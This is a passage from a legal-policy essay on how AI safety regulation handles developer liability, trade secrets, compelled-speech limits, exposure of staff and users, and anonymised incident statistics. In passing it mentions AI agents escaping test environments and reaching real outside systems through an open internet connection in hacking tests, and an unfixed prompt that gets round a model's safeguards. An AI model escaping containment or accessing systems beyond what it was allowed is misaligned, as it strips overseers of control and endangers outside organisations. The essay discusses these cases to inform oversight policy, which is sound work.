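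Liability deters a developer less when the developer can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, and its developer has $5 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million. If a safeguard costs $200 million and removes the risk, society should want the developer to buy it, but fear of lawsuits alone gives the developer no reason to. If victims have only a 50% chance of tracing the harm and winning, the developer's expected loss falls to $25 million.

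Developers usually know more about their models than officials do, which is a reason to rely on liability. That advantage is smaller for weapons, where the government has classified knowledge. The other considerations favour rules set in advance for the largest risks. Victims of an epidemic may never learn which model helped to cause it, and the person who removed a downloaded model's safeguards may be unable to compensate them.

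Shavell's argument supports acting before harm occurs, but the state can do that without requiring a permit. In the example, it could require the $200 million safeguard and fine developers that released a model without it. It could also make them carry insurance, though an insurer would have trouble pricing a risk that nobody has measured. A permit has an advantage when officials need to check the safeguard before release because a later fine wouldn't undo the damage.

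## Whether companies can claim privacy or secrecy

Officials can check a safeguard before release only if the developer shows them how it works and where it fails. A developer that doesn't want to do this can raise three objections, which people often confuse. It can claim privacy, meaning that the state has no right to look, and if that claim succeeds the regulator doesn't get the file. It can claim trade secrets, which are a form of property. Officials may then look but must not let competitors see, so this claim mostly keeps the file from the public. Or it can claim a right not to speak, because the state is making it write something it would not otherwise have written. That claim can block a reporting requirement even if only the regulator would read the report.

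### How little privacy a company has

In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld a Federal Trade Commission order requiring salt producers to report how they were obeying a court decree against collusion, even though the Commission hadn't accused them of breaking it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that corporations can claim "no equality with individuals in the enjoyment of a right to privacy". An agency's demand for information only has to be within its powers, reasonably definite and relevant. A statutory requirement that developers file their safety tests would easily meet those conditions.

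In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Court relied partly on *Morton Salt* to uphold the Bank Secrecy Act, which makes banks keep customer records and routinely report large cash transactions. Two justices in the majority warned that much wider reporting could intrude on customers' private lives. A developer might therefore have a better argument if a regulator demanded its users' chatbot conversations, but the privacy at stake would be the users'. Rules that make organisations name their donors or owners also affect people more than companies.

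Companies have no "personal privacy" under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law. In *FCC v. AT&T* (2011), a trade group representing AT&T's competitors had requested files from an investigation into whether the company had overcharged a programme for schools. AT&T invoked an exemption for law-enforcement records whose release would invade personal privacy, and the Supreme Court unanimously rejected its claim. The Federal Communications Commission had already agreed, however, to withhold AT&T's pricing data under a separate exemption for commercial secrets.

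A company has some right to a neutral review before it hands over records. Los Angeles let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the ordinance, five to four, because owners had no chance to challenge a demand before facing a penalty. The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result in 2002, in a case where French inspectors had seized thousands of documents from road-building companies without a judge's permission.

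*Patel* mainly threatens surprise inspections, since a scheduled filing gives a developer weeks to sue. The Court makes an exception for a few "closely regulated" industries, such as mining and firearms. Government lawyers could argue that frontier AI is dangerous enough to qualify, but the *Patel* majority called the exception narrow and refused to extend it to hotels.

### When publishing a secret is a taking

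A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Once published, it is no longer a trade secret. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court applied that rule to data that pesticide makers had given to the Environmental Protection Agency.

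The result depended on what confidentiality the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted each piece of data. Before October 1972, the statute guaranteed none, so Monsanto could not reasonably expect any. From then until September 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so publishing that data could be a taking. After that, the statute specified which health and safety data the agency could publish, and a company that still applied to sell a pesticide accepted those terms. Even for data from the middle period, Monsanto could claim compensation but could not stop the agency from publishing.

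An AI law should therefore state, before developers hand over any information, what officials may publish. If Congress promised complete secrecy and later allowed publication, the government might have to pay developers for information they had already submitted.

Advance warning may not always be enough. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, even though companies knew about the law before they filed. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court described *Monsanto* as a decision about selling hazardous substances. On that reading, the more dangerous a model is, the stronger the government's argument for publishing safety data about it, though some of that data would also be more useful to attackers.

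In *Pharmaceutical Research & Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected drug companies' takings challenge to an Oregon price-reporting law. Oregon normally keeps trade secrets in the reports confidential but can publish them if the public interest requires it. The companies argued that any use of this exception would be a taking. Because they challenged the exception as a whole, a company could presumably still sue over a particular publication.

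Companies also worry that someone will request their files from the agency under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act exempts confidential commercial information, and for decades courts generally required a company to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for the amount each store received in food stamps. It held that information is confidential at least if its owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Most of what a company files about an unreleased AI model would meet both conditions, including embarrassing material that no competitor could use.

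The exemption lets an agency withhold a document but doesn't by itself forbid release. A separate law, the Trade Secrets Act, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority.

### What the AI laws promise

Developers can redact trade secrets from the reports they publish under SB 53 without an official's agreement. Andrea Martinez, writing in the American University Business Law Review, points out that the redaction rule covers the developer's own trade secrets but may not cover those of its suppliers and partners. A developer might have to argue that another law requires it to redact those.

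The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives the strongest protection to summaries of risk from internal use. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know and guard the documents against unauthorised access. Incident reports are less protected, because officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government as long as they first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. Both kinds of document are exempt from California's public-records law, but a copy sent to the federal government would come under federal records law.

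Article 78 of the EU AI Act places a broader duty on the Commission and national authorities. They must protect trade secrets and source code, request only strictly necessary data, secure what they receive and delete it when they no longer need it. However, anyone in the EU can ask the Commission for documents, and it can release commercially sensitive ones if there is an overriding public interest.

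Executive Order 14409 has the least detailed terms. As published in the Federal Register, it makes government access to a model subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. It doesn't define these requirements, and the framework that was supposed to define them was still unpublished in October. Developers can't enforce the order in court, so they need a separate agreement. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) advised companies to insist on legal and technical protection before sharing a model, because foreign spies or people filing records requests might try to get it.

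### When a report counts as compelled speech

Courts normally apply strict scrutiny when a government compels speech, but they are more lenient when it requires sellers to give buyers facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to disclose this. Under the ruling, a state may compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Some lower courts have accepted purposes other than preventing deception, such as health.

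The Supreme Court limited the rule in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed clinics that opposed abortion to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court held that *Zauderer* didn't apply, because the notice was about services the state provided and a highly controversial subject. It said it was not questioning long-established health and safety warnings.

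Two 2024 rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, make AI reporting requirements harder to defend in court. One, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The court found the requirement likely unconstitutional because it forced companies to take positions on contested political questions. California later agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

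The other ruling, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, concerned assessments that online businesses had to write before launching services that children were likely to use. They had to assess whether children could be exposed to harmful content and plan how to reduce the risk. The court held that the First Amendment applied even though the state said it would keep the assessments confidential, and that the requirement was likely unconstitutional. But it added that a duty to measure and report certain other risks might be acceptable. Its main objection was that companies had to judge which content was bad for children, which a report on whether a model can break into computer networks would not require.

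The Ninth Circuit has since been more willing to uphold requirements to report facts. In *Stolfi* (2025), it treated Oregon's required drug-price reports as commercial speech because they contain economic facts about particular products on sale. The reporting requirement therefore faced only intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule must serve a substantial public interest and be reasonably fitted to that interest.

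On 9 November 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a divided Ninth Circuit panel drew a sharper distinction in a case about California's climate disclosure laws. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, comparing these figures to product warnings for investors. But it found that requiring reports on suppliers' and customers' emissions was likely unconstitutional, because those reports concerned other people's conduct and were too remote from the company's own business.

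The panel also ruled against a law requiring companies to report on their climate-related financial risks. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) explains that companies would have had to make predictive and subjective judgements. Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked even the reports on companies' own emissions, arguing that facts don't become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. The ruling is preliminary, and a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges or the Supreme Court could take up the case.

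### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

Elon Musk's company xAI raised both the trade-secret and compelled-speech objections when it sued in December 2025 over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, how much there is and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. The law has no exemption for trade secrets and covers systems released since 2022.

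On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training data law while the case continues. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI hadn't shown its own were unusual, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him as saying that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". On compelled speech, he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, which isn't enough to block the law before the case is decided.

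Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that a general summary would reveal much. A developer can say that it filters its data without explaining how, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries. xAI's best argument may be about older models. California can argue that developers accept the disclosure duty as a condition of doing business in the state, but a company that released a model in 2023 can't go back and decline that condition. Hattingh also finds it plausible that giving the information only to regulators would serve some of the law's purposes.

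The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited the drug-price and climate rulings. One of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the duty remained in force, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

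### One file, tested item by item

Suppose a statute requires a developer to file four things before release: a summary of the model's architecture, its safety test results, a description of an unfixed weakness, and the developer's opinion of the model's risks. None of these raises a serious privacy problem if the developer can challenge the demand before paying a penalty. The outcome of the other two objections depends on the item.

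| Item | Disclosure to the regulator | Disclosure to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture summary | Defensible if it is relevant and stays secret | Defensible only in general terms |
| Test results | Defensible | Defensible as a summary without dangerous details |
| Unfixed weakness | Defensible if few officials have access | Defensible after a fix; before that, only as a general warning |
| Opinion of the risks | Probably defensible if the law names specific physical dangers | Doubtful |

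An architecture summary would disclose a model's parameter count and how the model divides work among its parts, both of which can be trade secrets. Officials may need these details to check a developer's estimate of training compute, and the EU already requires developers to supply them on request. A confidential filing doesn't destroy the secret, and the speech objection is also weak because the filing contains facts about the company's own product. Publishing the details would give competitors valuable information, while most users would learn little about safety. Congress might be able to require publication for future models by giving notice under *Monsanto*, but doing so would invite a lawsuit for a small public benefit.

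The test results are the easiest item to justify. "The model broke into the simulated network in 12 of 12 runs" is a fact about what a company is selling, which makes it closer to a product warning than the emissions figures were. Even Judge Bennett's objection has less force here, because the results describe the product itself. A developer may have a trade secret in how it runs a test, but it can usually report the score without revealing that. The public version should leave out the prompts that produced instructions for a pathogen. Legislators should also avoid requiring scores for bias or misinformation, since a court could compare those with the reports in *X Corp.*

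The Oregon reports concerned drugs already on sale, while a pre-release file describes a product nobody can buy yet. Judge Bernal's reasoning covers potential as well as actual transactions, which should include a planned launch. That reasoning applies less well if the developer intends to use the model only internally. The state would then have to rely more on its interest in preventing accidents than on its interest in informing customers.

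A developer may know of a prompt that gets round its model's safeguards about half the time, and have no reliable fix. A regulator deciding whether to object to the release needs to know about it. But a government office that held dozens of such descriptions would attract spies. In January 2024 hackers got into a system where the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency kept chemical plants' assessments of their own vulnerabilities, though the agency found no evidence that they had taken any data. Officials could reduce the danger by reading the most sensitive details on the developer's premises and keeping no copy.

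Publishing the prompt before a fix would help attackers, and SB 53 allows redactions for cybersecurity and public safety. But secrecy shouldn't last indefinitely. Security researchers often give a software company about 90 days before they publish a flaw, but some weaknesses in AI models may have no complete fix. After a set period, an official could decide whether to extend the secrecy. Meanwhile, the developer should at least say publicly that its safeguards have a known weakness. If it described them as reliable in a report without mentioning the weakness, it could violate SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements.

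Requiring a company to disclose its opinion of its own risks is the hardest requirement to defend under the First Amendment, even though that opinion may contain no trade secrets. *NetChoice* shows that keeping the disclosure confidential doesn't remove the First Amendment problem, and *Sanchez* shows that courts distinguish facts from predictions. But the state has a stronger interest here than in either case, because it is trying to prevent mass deaths. It can also argue that it needs to know why a developer thinks a worrying test result is acceptable. That argument is strongest if the law requires the company to address defined dangers, such as attacks on computer networks, and lets it reach its own conclusion.

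Requiring developers to publish the opinion is legally riskier still, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. California can argue that it isn't making developers adopt the state's views, because each developer writes the framework behind its own assessment. No court appears to have ruled on this yet. If a court struck down the requirement, the law's severability clause might keep the rest in force. To reduce the legal risk, a legislature could require developers to publish the tests they ran, the results, the limits they had set in advance and the safeguards they added. It could then ask for the opinion in confidence or make it optional.

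## How disclosure can identify people and firms

A safety report can name the engineer who wrote it or quote a user's conversation, and neither the name nor the conversation is a trade secret. Courts protect people from exposure far more strongly than they protect companies.

### Lists of members and donors

In 1956 Alabama's attorney general sued to expel the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, for operating in the state without registering as an outside corporation. A judge ordered it to hand over many records, including the names and addresses of all its Alabama members. The NAACP eventually produced almost everything except the members' names, and the judge fined it $100,000.

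The Supreme Court overturned the fine in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). According to the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, members whose names had been revealed had lost jobs and faced economic reprisals and physical threats. Alabama blamed private citizens for this, but the Court answered that they could act only after the state had forced the names to be disclosed. Alabama also had little use for the membership list, because it wanted to know whether the NAACP was doing business in the state, and the organisation had already admitted to operating there since 1918.

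The NAACP gave Alabama the names of its directors and officers and its total number of members. The Court saw no constitutional problem with Alabama's demands for this information.

California later collected donors' names in bulk by requiring charities that raised money there to give the state attorney general Schedule B, a tax form listing their largest donors. Two charities refused, and in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) the Supreme Court struck down the requirement for all charities. The Court applied "exacting scrutiny", under which a disclosure rule must be narrowly tailored to an important interest, though it need not be the least restrictive option.

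California had an important interest in catching fraud, but the trial judge found that the forms had played a part in only five of about 540 investigations over ten years. An investigator who suspected a charity could send it a subpoena or an audit letter, and California couldn't show that these methods worked badly. The Court concluded that the state wanted the forms mostly for convenience.

California had promised to keep the donor forms secret but accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them on its website. An expert for one of the charities found he could open hundreds of thousands of confidential documents by changing a digit in a web address. When the Ninth Circuit ruled for the state in *AFP v. Becerra*, Judge Sandra Ikuta objected that the decision let officials put donors at risk for a list they didn't need, as long as they promised to be more careful. The Supreme Court later held that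 the rule would be invalid even if the public never saw the names.

These cases protect people who join or fund groups that argue for a cause. Working for an AI company is mostly a commercial relationship, so a court would probably apply a less strict test to a rule requiring developers to name their staff. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling could affect other disclosure laws, according to SCOTUSblog's *Divided court invalidates California donor-disclosure rules* (2021). Even if she is wrong, legislators could reasonably follow the Court's advice and avoid collecting names that officials can request later.

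### People behind company names in Europe

The EU once required governments to publish the name and town of everyone who received certain farm subsidies, along with the amount they received. In *Volker und Markus Schecke and Eifert* (2010), a farming partnership and an individual farmer challenged the rule before the European Court of Justice. The Court agreed that taxpayers have an interest in how governments spend public money. But it struck down the rule for individuals, because legislators had not considered a milder version, such as naming only people who received large or frequent payments.

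The Court also held that a company can claim this kind of data protection only if its official name identifies a person, as the partnership's did. It still let governments publish the names of companies and partnerships, partly because checking whether each name identified someone would be an unreasonable burden.

In 2022 the Court considered Luxembourg's register of *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately own or control a company. An EU directive against money laundering had made such registers public, including each owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and share of the business. One challenger, a businessman, said this exposed him and his family to kidnapping and extortion.

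The Court struck down the general public's access to the registers. It reasoned that anyone could view and copy the data, and that owners would then struggle to defend themselves against abuse. Officials could keep using the registers, and the Court accepted that journalists and groups fighting money laundering have a legitimate interest in them. In 2024, the EU adopted a directive giving such people access.

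An AI register could raise the same issue. New York's disclosure statement for AI developers lists their main owners and three contacts. A European government could easily justify publishing a developer's name, but would find it hard to justify publishing those other details.

### The Corporate Transparency Act

The United States tried a confidential register of the people who own or control companies. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, most small companies had to give the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) the name, birth date, address and identity document of anyone who had substantial control of the company or owned at least 25% of it. Congress exempted companies with more than 20 employees and over $5 million in annual sales, so the leading AI developers would not have had to file.

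Small businesses challenged the Act in several courts. A federal judge in Alabama held it unconstitutional in March 2024, and another in Texas blocked it nationwide that December, but the Supreme Court lifted the Texas order a few weeks later. In December 2025 the Eleventh Circuit reversed the Alabama ruling in *National Small Business United v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*, holding that Congress can regulate anonymous ownership because of its effect on commerce. The court also found the reporting requirement reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, since it applied to all covered companies alike and collected limited information. The judges noted that the Act restricts which agencies can see the data and requires regular audits. The challengers had dropped their First Amendment claim, so the court did not compare owners with donors.

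The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 5 October 2026, according to Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026).

By then the Treasury had stopped applying most of the Act. In March 2025 it exempted every company formed in the United States, which cut the number of covered companies from about 32 million to about 20,000 (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, 2026). In August 2026 it made the exemption permanent and promised to delete what Americans had already reported (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The Act remains law, so a later administration could restore the reporting requirement (National Law Review, *Corporate Transparency Act Update*, 2026).

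Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October. They claim the Treasury had no authority to exempt more than 99.9% of the companies covered by the Act, according to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* (2026). They also want to stop the deletion of the roughly 15 million reports, which they expect by February 2027. Two county prosecutors, from Minnesota and Arizona, have filed their own suit to save the reports. Dickinson Wright described the states' case as unresolved in late November.

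The prosecutors make a good argument for collecting names in advance. CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law* quotes them as saying that police "cannot know in advance which companies will warrant scrutiny". Without the register, they say, investigators must subpoena one bank after another and often get limited or inaccurate information. The Treasury replies that "indiscriminate collection" yields little high-value information and burdens law-abiding businesses.

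This doesn't contradict what the Supreme Court said about donors, because an investigator who suspects a charity knows which charity to ask for its donor list. With a shell company, the investigator may not know whom to ask. Officials need an AI developer's name and test results before release because they can't request a file about a model they have never heard of. If something looks wrong later, they can get the names of the engineers who ran the tests from the developer.

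### Whom an AI filing could expose

People can sometimes be identified from a file even after their names are removed. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that postcode, birth date and sex were enough to uniquely identify 87% of Americans. A later study put the figure at 63%. A job title and the date of a meeting could likewise identify someone at an AI company.

Whistleblowers are especially easy to identify this way. The safety staff whom SB 53 protects may be a small group even at a large developer. If four people attended the meeting where a manager dismissed a test result, a complaint that describes the meeting could only have come from one of those four. Protected employees can sue over retaliation and seek an injunction, as National Law Review explains, but a court can't restore their anonymity.

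Incident reports can also identify outsiders. In AISI's July incident, part of the agent's exchange with the open-source maintainer was public, so a report that quoted it would let anyone find the maintainer by searching for the quote.

| Person | How a filing could expose them | A safer design |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Names on test reports; job titles in a small team | List roles and name one senior officer; the developer keeps the staff names for investigators |
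| Whistleblowers | Dates, quotations or documents that few people had seen | A separate channel, with no copy to the developer and the details rewritten before others see them |
| Outside testers | Names or distinctive methods in the results | Name the testing organisation, which answers for its staff |
| Users and victims | Chat logs, account details, searchable quotations | Describe what happened; officials read the logs only if they need them |

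Naming one senior officer fits the distinction in *NAACP v. Alabama*, where the organisation disclosed its leaders' names but not its members'. It also gives the regulator someone to question. Hobbyists who publish altered models have no company to file for them and would have to use their own names, so a filing rule that covered them would face the anonymity objection from *Watchtower*.

A statute should also say how long the regulator keeps each part of a filing. Test results may be useful for years because officials can compare them with later models' results, but an agency rarely needs a user's chat log once it has closed the case. The dispute over FinCEN's records suggests that legislators should set these retention periods before anyone files.

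### When a total reveals a firm

Companies often ask a regulator to publish only totals, so that nobody can see which firm reported what. Totals hide this well in industries with thousands of firms but badly in frontier AI, where five companies built 23 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list.

National statistical offices face the same problem when they publish figures about businesses, and the EU helped to pay for a manual on such problems, by Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025), *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control*. One common test, which Statistics Netherlands includes in its methods for tables, is the *p-percent rule*. It treats a total as unsafe if everything outside the two largest contributions is less than *p* percent of the largest:

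total − largest − second largest < (*p* / 100) × largest.

The statistical office chooses *p*. A higher value gives firms more protection and makes more totals unpublishable.

Suppose five developers report that their agents escaped from a test environment 40, 30, 3, 2 and 1 times, and the state publishes only the total, 76. The second developer can subtract its own 30 from the total and conclude that the developer with the most escapes had at most 46. That estimate is only 15% above the true number.

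The three smallest contributions add up to 6. If *p* is 20, the limit is 20% of 40, or 8. Since 6 is less than 8, the state should not publish the total under the rule.

The office only has to check what the second-largest firm can learn about the largest. Every other firm has a smaller number to subtract, so its estimate of the largest is worse. The developer with 3 escapes could conclude only that the largest had at most 73. Estimates of the smaller firms would also be further off in percentage terms.

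A simpler rule used in some official statistics requires at least three contributors, none with 60% or more of the total. The example passes because 40 is 53% of 76, but the second developer can still make a close estimate.

One weakness of the p-percent rule is that it assumes the second developer knows nothing about the small ones. If the three smallest developers had reported 10 escapes between them, the second developer's upper limit for the largest developer's count would be 50, which is 25% too high, and the total would pass. But if the second developer could already guess the small developers' numbers to within 50%, perhaps from news reports, its error would be at most 5 escapes, or 12.5% of the true figure. The total would fail under a stricter version, the *pq-rule*, which allows for this outside knowledge. AI companies watch one another closely and hire one another's staff, so the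 stricter version suits them better.

Leaving out an unsafe number may not be enough either. If a report gives 76 escapes overall and 50 outside biology testing, anyone can work out that biology testing had 26. The office has to check every number that readers could use to calculate the missing one, including numbers that another state publishes about the same incidents.

### California's yearly summary

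Starting on 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must write a similar report about complaints from protected employees. Both reports must leave out information that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. SB 53 sets no numerical test for anonymity.

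The p-percent rule suggests that the office will often be unable to publish a total safely. If only two developers reported incidents, nothing remains after subtracting the two largest contributions, so the total always fails the rule. The law defines a critical safety incident so narrowly that it is quite possible only one or two developers will report in a given year.

Descriptions of incidents reveal identities more readily than totals do. If the office wrote that agents in a hacking test had broken into a platform for sharing AI models, readers would know it meant OpenAI and Hugging Face. The office could describe the event as "unauthorised access to an outside system", but legislators would learn almost nothing from that. Ziosi and colleagues list the handling of incident information among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years.

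The office could combine several years or types of incident until the total was safe to publish. That would protect the developers, but it would also delay the warning and hide whether one kind of incident was becoming more common.

### What aviation does differently

American aviation has a longer record of publishing reports without names. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have been able to report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The system now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

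The reporter's name and contact details are on a strip at the top of the form. A NASA analyst may call the reporter with questions before returning the strip, and keeps no copy of it. Before the report goes into a public database, NASA removes the names of people and airlines, reduces the date to a month and replaces the exact time with a six-hour block. Except in cases of accidents or crimes, the FAA doesn't use the reports to punish people, and someone who reports an unintentional mistake within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

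NASA can conceal who filed an aviation safety report by removing a few details, because thousands of similar flights take off every day. Removing similar details from a report on an AI incident would do little to conceal its source, since only a few companies could have been involved and newspapers may already have covered it. The aviation reports are also voluntary, so NASA can't use them to measure how often a problem happens.

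The National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports name the airline but normally leave out the pilots' names. Passengers and other airlines need to know which company's procedures failed, but rarely who was flying the plane. AI regulators could make the same distinction between companies and individuals.

### When naming the firm is the purpose

The Eleventh Circuit upheld the Corporate Transparency Act because ending anonymous ownership was a legitimate goal. Many AI disclosure rules have a similar purpose. A release report without the developer's name would be nearly useless, because customers couldn't use it to avoid an unsafe developer and victims wouldn't know whom to sue. The law has no reason to protect a developer from losing customers over an accurate report, unless the report would reveal a trade secret or help someone attack a weakness the developer hasn't fixed.

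The case for hiding the company's name is stronger for voluntary reports of near misses. A developer that expects bad publicity will tend not to report an agent that almost escaped, and other developers will then miss the chance to fix the same flaw. Pilots are also more willing to report to NASA because it is neutral and can't take away their licences. In California, developers report incidents to one office and another brings lawsuits, but SB 53 doesn't forbid the first from sharing reports with the second.

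A state could therefore publish serious incidents under the developer's name once the immediate danger has passed, and collect near misses through a neutral body. That body would do better to publish lessons than totals. For example, "Agents in a hacking test reached real organisations through an open internet connection" describes both Anthropic's incidents and AISI's. Readers couldn't tell which of them had reported, but other testers would know what to check.
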